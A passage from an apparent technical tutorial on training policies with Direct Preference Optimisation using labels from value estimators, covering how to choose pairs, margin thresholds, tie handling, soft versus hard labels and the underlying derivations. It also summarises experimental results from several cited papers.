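Half the variance in the estimates is now real and half is noise. If two estimates differ by $g$, the best guess is that the true values differ by $g/2$, with a remaining uncertainty of 0.1. The chance that the order is right is therefore

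$$P(\text{correct}\mid g)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g/2}{0.1}\right)=\Phi(5g)$$

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. The expected gap between the top and bottom scores grows with the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Expected estimated gap, top to bottom | Expected true gap | Chance that a pair with this estimated gap is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 93% |
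| 10 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 98.5% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.35 | over 99.9% |

Actual gaps vary around these averages, which lowers overall accuracy to 75% for two candidates and about 97% for ten. Most of the benefit comes from the first ten candidates. Going from 10 to 100 takes ten times the computation and adds 0.14 to the true gap.

These results depend on the assumptions. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected estimated gap for ten candidates rises to 0.69, but the true gap falls to 0.14 and the accuracy at that gap falls to 86%. A wide spread of scores can therefore indicate a bad estimator. The Gaussian assumption matters even more, because it makes huge errors almost impossible. If one action in a hundred has a score that is far too high, a set of ten candidates contains such an action about 10% of the time and a set of a hundred about 63% of the time, and the rule will usually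 mark it as chosen.

A milder rule pairs the best candidate with a random one. Under the original assumptions, the best of ten beats a separate random sample by 0.11 in true value, half the gap between the extremes. Kim and colleagues analysed this rule in a simplified model, where the policy outputs a number scattered around its current guess and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target. They derived a formula for the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the pairs determine the policy's parameters. The best of ten carries nearly twice as much information as an ordinary sample when the policy is far from the target, but only about half as much when the policy is centred on it, because the best sample is then close to the policy's average. Best-of-N sampling should therefore help most early in training.

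Kim and colleagues also tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter language model. They replaced the chosen answers in a public dataset with the best of several samples from the model, as scored by a reward model. The resulting policy beat one trained on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second round with samples from the improved policy, the figure was 58.6%.

### What happened with up to 400 samples

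Going by the Gaussian calculation alone, adding candidates should always help or at least do no harm. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this on text with four models, two each from the Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B families. They sampled between 5 and 200 answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used DPO to train each model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, an 805-question benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, and mainly used the win rate corrected for answer length.

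Performance stalled or fell as the number of samples grew. The decline was clearest for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, even though the training loss kept getting lower. The instruction-tuned Mistral model improved slightly before it declined, and the other two models fluctuated or got worse.

To find out whether the preferred or the rejected answer was causing the problem, Xiao and colleagues selected seven of 200 answers per prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 policies. The best results usually came from pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct,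 that pairing reached 48.2%, about three points more than the conventional method with five samples.

A follow-up with 400 samples on the same model shows the pattern when the chosen answer is always the highest-scoring one:

| Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
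| One standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% |

Pairs with small score gaps trained models poorly. In the 200-sample experiment, a model trained to prefer answers two standard deviations above the mean over answers one standard deviation above it reached only 34.6%. Even so, none of the 21 pairings made a model worse than it was before DPO.

Xiao and colleagues stress the position two standard deviations below the mean, but in this table anything from there up to the mean works about equally well. Taking the very lowest-scoring answer gives worse results. They attribute this to overfitting, because the extremes are outliers that the model learns to tell apart without learning anything that carries over. Wrong labels are a less likely cause, since a very large gap in scores should make the order more reliable. The size of the drop in performance also suggests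 that the low scores aren't Gaussian. If they were, the lowest of 200 answers would be only about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, which is not much lower than two. The lowest-scoring answers may be unusual failures, such as garbled text, that the model would almost never produce anyway.

Their practical recipe takes the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected answer and the highest-scoring of all $n$ samples as the chosen one. With this rule, performance improved as $n$ grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. A second reward model also produced gains that levelled off.

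These experiments used a reward model that judged whole answers, not a value estimator that scored single steps. A language model can write hundreds of answers to a prompt, but an agent in the mug game may have only a dozen sensible commands, and there may be no action that scores two standard deviations below the mean. With four to ten candidates, pairing the best with the worst is close to the recipe anyway, so the warning applies mainly to developers who sample many more.

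### Covering the alternatives

A pair can have the right label and still add little, because other pairs have already settled the same question. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* studies this as a problem of experimental design. It asks how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward and the same penalty for leaving the reference policy. For $n$ labelled pairs drawn according to a sampling rule $D$, and large enough $n$, the shortfall is at most

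$$\frac{C}{n}\,\operatorname{tr}\!\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $C$ is a constant and † denotes a generalised inverse. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how much the pairs reveal about each direction in which the policy's parameters could move, and $I$ measures how much each direction affects the policy's behaviour. The expression is large when the pairs reveal little about a direction that matters. A lower bound of the same form holds for any training method, so a developer can't escape the problem by replacing DPO.

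The best sampling rule minimises this expression. Computing it exactly requires the optimal policy, which is not yet known, but substituting the reference policy works nearly as well if the two are close. In a simulation with a lopsided reference policy and small differences in reward, this substitute performed about as well as the ideal rule. Picking pairs at random was less efficient. Picking actions in proportion to their probability under the reference policy did badly and hardly improved with more labels, because most comparisons involved the same few actions. In a second simulation, the method's shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than that of an earlier selection method called Dope. The method also helped with real language models. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on 80,400 pairs selected from a public dataset of 160,800 won more comparisons, as judged by GPT-4.1, than one trained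 on an arbitrary 80,400.

These results assume that labels are expensive and randomly noisy. The labels follow the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that one option wins is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If a labeller under this model compares the same two answers ten times, each comparison adds evidence. A value estimator gives the same result every time, so extra labels take almost no compute but don't average out its errors. There is then little reason to ration labels, but covering the alternatives still matters. Removing duplicate candidates before forming pairs is a simple way to do this, because it keeps the policy's most likely action from crowding out the rest.

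### How large a gap to require

Many developers also require a minimum gap δ between the two scores. The developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses, and *REAL* (2024) found that highly similar responses are more prone to wrong labels. For random pairs, the Gaussian example shows the tradeoff:

| Minimum estimated gap δ | Share of pairs kept | Accuracy of a pair exactly at δ | Average accuracy of kept pairs |
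|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 69% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 84% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 93% | 97% |
| 0.4 | 5% | 98% | 99% |

Raising δ from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the share of wrong labels from 15% to 3%, but discards nearly four-fifths of the pairs that remain at 0.1. This is worthwhile if generating candidates takes little compute.

A value of δ that suits one estimator may be useless for another. The critic in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* had a median gap of 0.008, so a threshold of 0.1 would have removed most of its pairs. Setting δ at a percentile of the observed gaps is safer. For example, the 75th percentile keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps, and that critic was far more accurate on those pairs than on pairs overall.

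Discounting also shrinks the gap in Q-values between actions taken early in a task. If two actions differ by 0.1 in their chance of success and success comes 20 steps later, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces the gap to 0.036. A single threshold δ would then keep decisions near the end and discard equally important ones near the beginning. Separate thresholds for early and late steps avoid this.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with a small gap in DPO's *implicit reward*, on the grounds that a model has most to learn from these hard cases. An action's implicit reward is β times the log-ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. A small gap in this reward means that the policy has not yet learned to separate the two actions. The same pair can have a large gap in the estimator's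 scores, which means that its label is probably right, so this advice is compatible with selecting pairs with large score gaps.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combined the two into a single measure:

$$M=|r(a_1)-r(a_2)|-|\hat r(a_1)-\hat r(a_2)|$$

Here $r$ is the scorer's reward and $\hat r$ is the policy's implicit reward. Training two language models on the 40% of pairs with the highest $M$ raised their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 and 6.2 points compared with training on a random 40%. Selecting pairs by $M$ also beat selecting them by either gap alone. Most of these experiments used SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy.

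A large score gap does not guarantee that the preferred answer is correct. In one of their examples, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy's implicit reward favoured the correct answer by 5.5. A measure that counts such disagreement as room for improvement gives this pair 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so the pair would be among the first selected. $M$ uses absolute values and is only 0.7 for this pair, below the average of about 1.3. However, selecting by $M$ also leaves out pairs in which the scorer is right and the policy is confidently wrong.

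Theory doesn't settle which pairs to choose either. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that DPO converges faster on pairs with large gaps in both the reward and the policy's probabilities, provided both gaps favour the same action. Such pairs are easy to learn from, but they mostly reinforce preferences the policy already has. With a value estimator, it is reasonable to require a clear gap in Q-values first, then favour pairs that the policy doesn't yet separate. In DPO, the second step can only begin after some training, because all log-ratios are zero while the policy still equals the reference policy.

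### What to do with ties

A pair that falls below δ is effectively a tie, and the simplest treatment is to drop it. Chen and colleagues tested keeping such pairs. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The two translations furthest apart in score formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair, in which the slightly higher one still counted as the winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse and kept the policy closer to the reference policy in *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

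Both effects have the same cause. If two options are equally good, the ideal policy keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference policy. DPO cannot represent a tie, so it trains the policy to favour whichever option was labelled better. Across many ties these updates largely cancel, which limits how much the policy changes and weakens what it learns from the clear pairs.

Chen and colleagues therefore changed the loss. Let $d$ be the difference between the implicit rewards of the two options. Ordinary DPO takes the probability of a win to be $\sigma(d)$. One of their variants uses

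$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(d-\alpha)$$

and assigns the remaining probability to a loss or a tie. With α at log 3, two equally good options tie half the time. For a pair marked as a tie, the loss is lowest at $d=0$, so training pulls the two options back towards their original balance. With this loss, the policy performed about as well as one trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and it stayed closer to the reference policy. It was also better at recognising ties in new data, with 72% correct against 33% at the lowest β tested.

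*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses a similar idea when nobody has marked the ties. It estimates whether a label is right, reversed or uninformative from the policy's own margin $m$, which is the same quantity as $d$. For uninformative labels, it applies the loss $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, which discourages a strong preference either way. A developer with a value estimator has a more direct signal, since close scores mark a likely tie. But close scores can also mean that the estimator has not learned to distinguish the actions. A tie loss would then train the policy to stay neutral between a good action and a bad one, while dropping the pair would avoid this.

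Ties are more useful when the developer knows that they are real. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) addresses the problem that DPO teaches a model to rely on features that merely happen to accompany the winning option, which more data of the same kind doesn't fix. The paper's solution is to build pairs that differ only in the irrelevant feature and choose the winner by coin flip. Moya and colleagues had earlier found that adding such pairs reduces the reliance on these features. In the mug game, the chosen actions might tend to come with longer written reasoning. The developer could then pair "go to shelf 1" after a long explanation with "go to shelf 1" after a short one, and let each version win half the time.

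## The Direct Preference Optimisation objective with value-based labels

The DPO loss uses each pair's label to adjust the policy's probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss for rewards, but the derivation also works with Q-values. It gives a specific target policy, which training reaches only if each label is the probability that one action is better than the other. Most systems use hard labels, which record only the preferred action, so training moves the policy toward a different policy from the target.

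### From Q-values to a loss

The derivation starts from a compromise between choosing high-valued actions and staying close to the reference policy. In each state, the ideal policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\;-\;\beta\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference policy. Lambert works through the algebra line by line. Collecting the terms under one logarithm turns the expression into

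$$\beta\log Z(s)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

where

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the best policy. The normalising term $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities under π* add up to 1.

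In the mug game, the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.6, and the estimator scores them 0.7 and 0.5. With β at 0.1, the unnormalised weights are 0.4 × e⁷ = 438.7 and 0.6 × e⁵ = 89.0, so the ideal probability of A is 438.7 / 527.7 = 0.83. That probability would be 0.45 with β at 1 and 0.97 with β at 0.05.

An agent with two possible actions could simply compute this. A language model can write far too many different strings for anyone to add up $Z(s)$, and DPO gets around the problem by never computing it. Taking logarithms and solving for the Q-value gives

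$$Q(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that $a_1$ beats $a_2$ is $\sigma(Q(s,a_1)-Q(s,a_2))$. The two copies of $\beta\log Z(s)$ cancel in the subtraction. What remains contains only probabilities under π* and the reference policy. Putting the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of π* and maximising the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss for a chosen action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$:

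$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(d)\big],\qquad d=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}$$

The margin $d$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards. At the ideal policy, it equals the difference in Q-values, which is 0.2 in the example.

The result also depends on which policy the Q-values assume for later decisions. The estimators described so far mostly assume the current policy, so π* is the best way to make one decision when the current policy makes all the later ones. In the example, using π* for that one decision raises the chance of success from 0.58 to 0.67. If the current policy is also the reference policy and the Q-values are exact, using π* in every state gives an agent at least as good as the current one, but usually not the best possible agent. A single run of DPO on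 an ordinary critic's labels is therefore one step of policy improvement. Getting the best possible agent would take the Q-values of the optimal regularised policy, which, as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, also include the KL costs of later steps.

### Why both actions must share a state

The normalising term depends on the state, so if the two actions come from different states $s_1$ and $s_2$, subtracting leaves $\beta\log Z(s_1)-\beta\log Z(s_2)$, which the DPO loss does not include.

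Suppose the agent in another game is standing at the open cabinet with a heated mug, and every action there leads to success 95% of the time. If one of those actions were paired with "go to shelf 1" from the earlier state, their labels would be 0.95 and 0.7, and DPO would make going to the shelf less likely. But the ideal policy makes going to the shelf more likely, and leaves the probabilities at the cabinet unchanged because all the actions there are equally good. The difference between the normalising terms contributes 0.32 to the gap of 0.25, and the actions themselves contribute −0.07.

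Within one state the problem disappears, because the state value cancels and the difference in Q-values equals the difference in advantages. The quantity $\beta\log Z(s)$ is a kind of state value. In the example it is 0.627, between the average of 0.58 and the better action's 0.7. It approaches the average when β is very large and the best available value when β is very small. An action's implicit reward at the optimum is its Q-value minus this quantity, which gives 0.073 for A and −0.127 for B. The implicit reward is therefore effectively an advantage, and a positive one means only that the action's Q-value is higher than $\beta\log Z(s)$ for its own state. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes a similar point about reward models, which approximate an advantage if people compare behaviours by how close each came to optimal.

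Comparing advantages directly also makes it possible to pair actions from different states. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) does this for stretches of behaviour several steps long. It assumes that the preferred stretch is usually the one with the higher discounted sum of optimal advantages. For example, two robot movements that stop short of the goal both earn a reward of 0, but the one that moves towards the goal has the higher advantages. The method then replaces each advantage with the logarithm of the policy's probability for that action, multiplied by a constant, and trains the policy on the comparisons. If a reference policy is added, the method reduces to ordinary DPO when each stretch is one step long and both begin in the same state.

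Hejna and colleagues took the labels in their main experiments from a critic, so the experiments directly test learning from value-based preferences. On six simulated robot-arm tasks, they cut 64-step segments from recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time, and ranked them with the Q-function of an agent that succeeded every time. When the policy received a numerical description of the scene rather than images and each segment appeared in just one comparison, their contrastive method beat the alternatives on five of the six tasks. With images and equally sparse comparisons, it did about as well as one of those alternatives, which learned a reward model from the same preferences and then ran implicit Q-learning, and it trained 1.6 times as fast. The critic had far more experience than a developer's first estimator would have, so these results provide little evidence about noisy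 labels.

The normalising term becomes a problem again when whole games are compared. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) derives a loss in which the leftover terms don't cancel because the winning and losing games differ in length. Its remedy includes weighting the steps, with the weight starting at 1 and falling towards 0 at the end of the game. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) uses single, unpaired examples, so it can't remove the term by subtracting one example from another and has to learn the state's value explicitly. Sampling two candidates in one state is much simpler than either method.

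### What one update does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,\mathbb E\Big[\sigma(-d)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen action up and that of the rejected action down. The factor $\sigma(-d)$ scales the update. It is one half at the start, when the policy equals the reference policy. It rises towards 1 if the policy's implicit reward is much higher for the rejected action than for the chosen one, and falls towards 0 as the chosen action's implicit reward becomes the higher of the two. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make a language model degenerate.

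The Q-values do not appear in the gradient, so a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same weight as a pair scored 0.51 and 0.50 if the policy's margin is the same on both. Pairs whose labels contradict the policy get the most weight, which helps when the policy is wrong but does harm when the label is wrong.

The loss constrains only the two actions' probabilities relative to each other. Suppose the reference policy gives the shelf 0.3, the cabinet 0.5 and the fridge 0.2, and training on "shelf beats cabinet" changes these to 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75. The loss falls because the cabinet's probability fell by a larger factor than the shelf's, but the agent now mostly opens the fridge, which is not the preferred action in any label. If every action had its own adjustable score, gradient training on this pair could not lower the shelf's probability. In a neural network the actions share parameters, so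 training can lower it. Lambert describes falling probabilities for both actions in a pair as one of DPO's core problems.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the problem to a simplification in how DPO regularises the policy. The full regulariser would need a sum over every possible response. Hejna and colleagues faced a similar problem because many policies fit a finite set of comparisons equally well, and some favour actions that never appear in the data. They gave the rejected segment less weight in the loss, which favours policies that keep the recorded actions likely. For an agent with few sensible commands, it also helps to include every likely command in at least one pair.

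### Soft labels, hard labels and the missing optimum

The derivation assumed labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. For actions scored 0.7 and 0.5, this means A should win with probability σ(0.2) = 0.55. A developer can draw winners at random with those odds, or put the probability $p$ straight into the loss:

$$-\,p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

Here $d$ is A's implicit reward minus B's. The derivative of the loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d)-p$, so the loss is lowest at $\sigma(d)=p=0.55$, or $d=0.2$. This matches the ideal policy's margin and gives A a probability of 0.83. If every pair is labelled this way, one policy fits all the labels exactly. The choice of pairs then doesn't affect the optimum, as long as comparisons link all the actions.

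A hard label sets $p$ to 1. The derivative becomes $\sigma(d)-1$, which is negative for every finite $d$, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. There is no best policy to arrive at, and A's probability tends to 1. With β at 0.1, the two kinds of label push the margin as follows:

| Margin $d$ | Probability of A | Push from the hard label | Push from the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
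| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.27 | −0.18 |

With the hard label, the gradient is almost as large at the ideal policy as at the start of training. Changing β affects only how fast the policy moves, not where training leads it. More generally, *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) explains that when preferences are deterministic, the Bradley–Terry reward is undefined, and training ignores the KL term and overfits. Theoretical work often excludes this case by assumption. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), for example, considers only policies with finite log-ratios and assumes that the loss has a minimum.

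The damage depends on whether the label is right. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the standard identity that a policy falls short of the regularised optimum π* by β times its KL divergence from π*. Always choosing A falls short by 0.018, although its success rate is higher than that of π* (0.70 against 0.67). Always choosing B, as a reversed label leads the policy to do, falls short by 0.178, about ten times as much. The penalty for leaving the reference policy protects against mistaken estimates, and hard labels remove that protection in the limit.

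Real training doesn't reach the limit, because developers use small learning rates and stop after a fixed number of updates, and the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. But stopping early isn't equivalent to using soft labels. If the policy is a simple table and training takes very small steps, A's probability takes about 2.7 times as long to reach 0.99 as to pass 0.83. A pair with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 follows the same path, although its ideal probability is only 0.45, so no single stopping time is right for both pairs.

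Conflicting labels also keep the margin finite, because a network that can't distinguish two similar states must fit the same margin to both. With β at 0.1, though, the fitted preference is still extreme. If A is preferred in 75% of such pairs, the loss is lowest at $d=\log 3$, or about 1.1, and A's probability is then 0.99997. A margin of 1.1 also corresponds to an impossible difference in Q-values when these are success probabilities, which can differ by at most 1.

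The cause is a mismatch of scale. Success probabilities differ by at most 1, so the plain Bradley–Terry formula never gives the better action more than a 73% chance of winning. A developer can sharpen the labels by a factor κ, using $\sigma(\kappa\,\Delta Q)$ for a difference of $\Delta Q$, and multiply β by κ to keep the optimum the same. With κ at 10 and β at 1, the label in the example rises from 0.55 to 0.88, while the ideal probability of A stays at 0.83. Labels that agree 75% of the time would then give A a probability of only 0.67.

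*C2-DPO* (2025) treats ordinary DPO as classification with hard labels, and argues that soft labels can restore the vanishing KL penalty. Label smoothing and identity preference optimisation (IPO), a related loss with a finite target margin, apply the same softness to every pair. A value estimator can supply a different probability for each pair.

### What the proofs cover

Two papers prove that preferences generated from Q-values lead to the right policy, and both proofs assume soft labels. *Agent Q* (2024) trains a web-browsing agent on pairs from a tree search. It proves that if the preference probabilities are $\sigma$ of the difference in Q-values, DPO recovers the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Q/\beta}$. The result adapts one from *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), where the pairs are alternative next steps in a solution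 and the labels depend on estimated advantages. However, the theorem in *Agent Q* doesn't describe the paper's own training, which uses hard labels. The algorithm keeps pairs whose values differ by more than a threshold and always marks the higher-valued option as chosen.

The Dual-Feedback Actor, from Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, applies the idea to simulated robots. It has no reference policy and compares the policy's own log-probabilities, scaled by a factor α. The main theorem concerns a table of actions in one state, with pairs drawn uniformly and labels that follow $\sigma(\kappa\,\Delta Q^*)$, where $Q^*$ is the optimal value when the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The loss then has exactly one minimum:

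$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ e^{\,\kappa\,Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$$

This is the optimal policy of soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm with the same randomness bonus, when the bonus has weight α/κ. The DPO derivation gives the same policy if the reference policy assigns equal probability to all actions. In the mug game with α/κ at 0.1, A would have a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.83, because the reference policy's higher probability for B would no longer affect the result.

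A remark after the theorem covers a case closer to practice, in which the labels are based on the current critic's values. Minimising the preference loss then gives the same policy as soft actor-critic's improvement step with that critic. Training on preferences can therefore replace the usual policy update without changing its target, and the critic's current errors carry over to the agent.

In practice, Khorasani and colleagues also use hard labels. For each recorded state, they pair the action the agent chose with one from the most similar state in memory. They score both actions in the original state, which meets the shared-state condition, and label the one with the higher Q-value as preferred. Over 10 million steps with five random seeds, the method matched or beat soft actor-critic on six control tasks, with smoother learning curves. They present this as confirmation of the theorem,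 but the theorem uses probabilistic labels, so the results are better evidence that hard labels can work when the pairs and critic are constantly refreshed. The method still needs rewards to train the critic. Khorasani and colleagues list noisy labels from early Q-estimates among its limitations.

### Why hard labels remain attractive

Soft labels require accurate score differences. Suppose the estimator ranks A above B but gives a gap of 0.4 when the true gap is 0.2. At β = 0.1, this error raises the optimal probability of A under soft labels from 0.83 to 0.97. An estimated gap of 0.1 would lower it to 0.64. The hard label is the same in all three cases.

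More generally, any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves every hard label unchanged, even if the transformation differs from state to state. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes the same argument for reward models that select the best of several answers: they need to preserve the true order, but not predict the probability that one answer wins. Hard labels therefore suit estimators trained on pairwise comparisons, whose scores are not probabilities of success. Requiring a minimum gap δ makes the scale of the scores matter again, unless the developer sets δ as a percentile.

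The same property helps when the scale of the rewards shifts during training. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, trained a small language model to choose experiments on a system of linked variables, such as fixing one variable at 1.3 and observing the rest. Early experiments teach a great deal and later ones very little, so the information gained per experiment falls about 500-fold. A critic has to keep relearning the scale. They assume that the reward factorises as

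$$r_t(a)=f(t)\,g(a)$$

where the positive factor $f(t)$ shrinks over time and $g(a)$ is the relative quality of the experiment. Whenever $g(a_1)>g(a_2)$, the first experiment has the higher reward at every $t$, so the hard label never changes. A soft label computed from the raw rewards would drift towards 0.5.

At each step, the model proposes four experiments. The system tries each one on a copy of the learner and pairs the best with the worst. On a benchmark with five variables, the median error was 0.61. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that relies on a critic, levelled off at 2.08 with the same reward, while its critic's prediction error grew from 0.02 to 3.8. The ranking of candidates changed little between episodes, with a rank correlation above 0.85.

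Cooper and Velasquez label pairs by trying the experiments out, so they avoid a learned critic. Their proposition protects against a change of scale but not against noise. If the true gaps shrink 500-fold and a learned estimator's errors don't, its labels become close to random, and DPO still gives them full weight. Insensitivity to scale is therefore most useful for a learned estimator when its errors shrink with the gaps. The proposition's assumption also holds only approximately for their own reward, which includes a small bonus for variety that doesn't shrink with the information gain.

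### When the action is a string of tokens

A language model writes an action as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the probability of the whole string as a product:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(a_j\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

The log-probability is therefore a sum over tokens, which the model can compute exactly in a single pass. Suppose "go to shelf 1" and "go to cabinet 1" each consist of four tokens. The first two tokens are the same, so their log-ratios cancel in the margin. If "1" is certain to follow in both cases, the whole difference between 0.4 and 0.6 lies in the third token, and DPO changes the policy where the commands diverge.

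Most agents also write reasoning before the command. *Agent Q* defines an action as a thought, a browser command and an explanation, plus a plan at the first step, and its loss uses their joint likelihood. Only the command affects the web page, but the other text stays in the agent's history and influences later decisions. A 200-token thought contributes 200 terms to the log-ratio and a short command only a few, so training can widen the margin by changing how the agent phrases its thoughts. Computing the probability of the command alone would require summing over every thought that could precede it, which is infeasible. If the estimator scores only the command, as in Wang and colleagues' web agent, DPO still trains on the reasoning even though the label contains no information about it.

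Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, go further and treat each token as an action, with the text so far as the state. A language model turns raw scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, into probabilities. They show that these logits always form an optimal Q-function for some reward on tokens. For the optimal policy, the log-ratio of one token is its advantage:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

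Summing this over the string cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the starting state. The starting value then cancels between two strings that start from the same state, just as $Z(s)$ did. With value-based labels, the estimator's Q-value for the finished command replaces the total reward. One label on a whole command can thus teach the model something about each token without separate token scores.

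This reading also suggests that a trained DPO model can score actions. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* trains a separate, smaller language model with DPO on pairs from a tree search, and uses its normalised log-probabilities as Q-values when the agent chooses between actions. The search values may be inaccurate, but DPO needs only the order of two actions, which is easier to get right. The trained model can also score states that the search never visited.

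The token-level result requires that each action lead to only one possible next state. This holds for text, because adding a given token to a string always produces the same new string. A web page or a robot's surroundings can respond unpredictably, so across several turns the intermediate values no longer cancel exactly, and the sum includes chance variation in each response. Comparing two finished games can therefore reward a poor action that happened to turn out well. A Q-value averages over the possible responses, so labelling two actions in the same state by their Q-values avoids this problem to the extent that the estimator has learned the average.

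## Training in one pass or in rounds, and what it has achieved

A value estimator learns from games that one policy played, and DPO then changes that policy. A single pass can still produce a better policy, but the labels become less accurate as the policy changes. The *performance difference lemma*, an identity from reinforcement learning, explains both effects.

### The gain from one pass

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy π over whole games. If π is the old policy and π′ the new one, then

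$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The gain is therefore the old policy's advantages, averaged over the states that the new policy visits and the actions it takes there, and summed over the steps of a game. Sham Kakade and John Langford proved this in 2002. The proof uses the fact that an action's advantage is the expected value of $r+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')-V^{\pi}(s)$. Adding these terms along a game cancels every intermediate state value and leaves the return minus the value of the starting state. The average return is $J(\pi')$, and the average value of the starting state is $J(\pi)$.

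If the new policy's average advantage is zero or more in every state, no term in the sum can be negative, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one. DPO on accurate labels shifts probability towards actions with higher advantages, which is why one pass can work.

Suppose the shelf in the mug game holds a mug 70% of the time. The cabinet always holds one, but the agent opens the door only half the time and otherwise walks away and fails. The old policy goes to the shelf with probability 0.4 and succeeds in 58% of games. One pass of DPO with soft labels and β = 0.1 raises the probability of going to the shelf to 0.83, as before. It also teaches the agent to open the door almost every time it reaches the cabinet.

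The first move contributes 0.83 × 0.12 − 0.17 × 0.08 = 0.086 to the gain. Opening the door has an advantage of 0.5, but the new policy goes to the cabinet in only 17% of games, so it contributes 0.17 × 0.5 = 0.085. Together they raise the success rate from 0.58 to 0.75.

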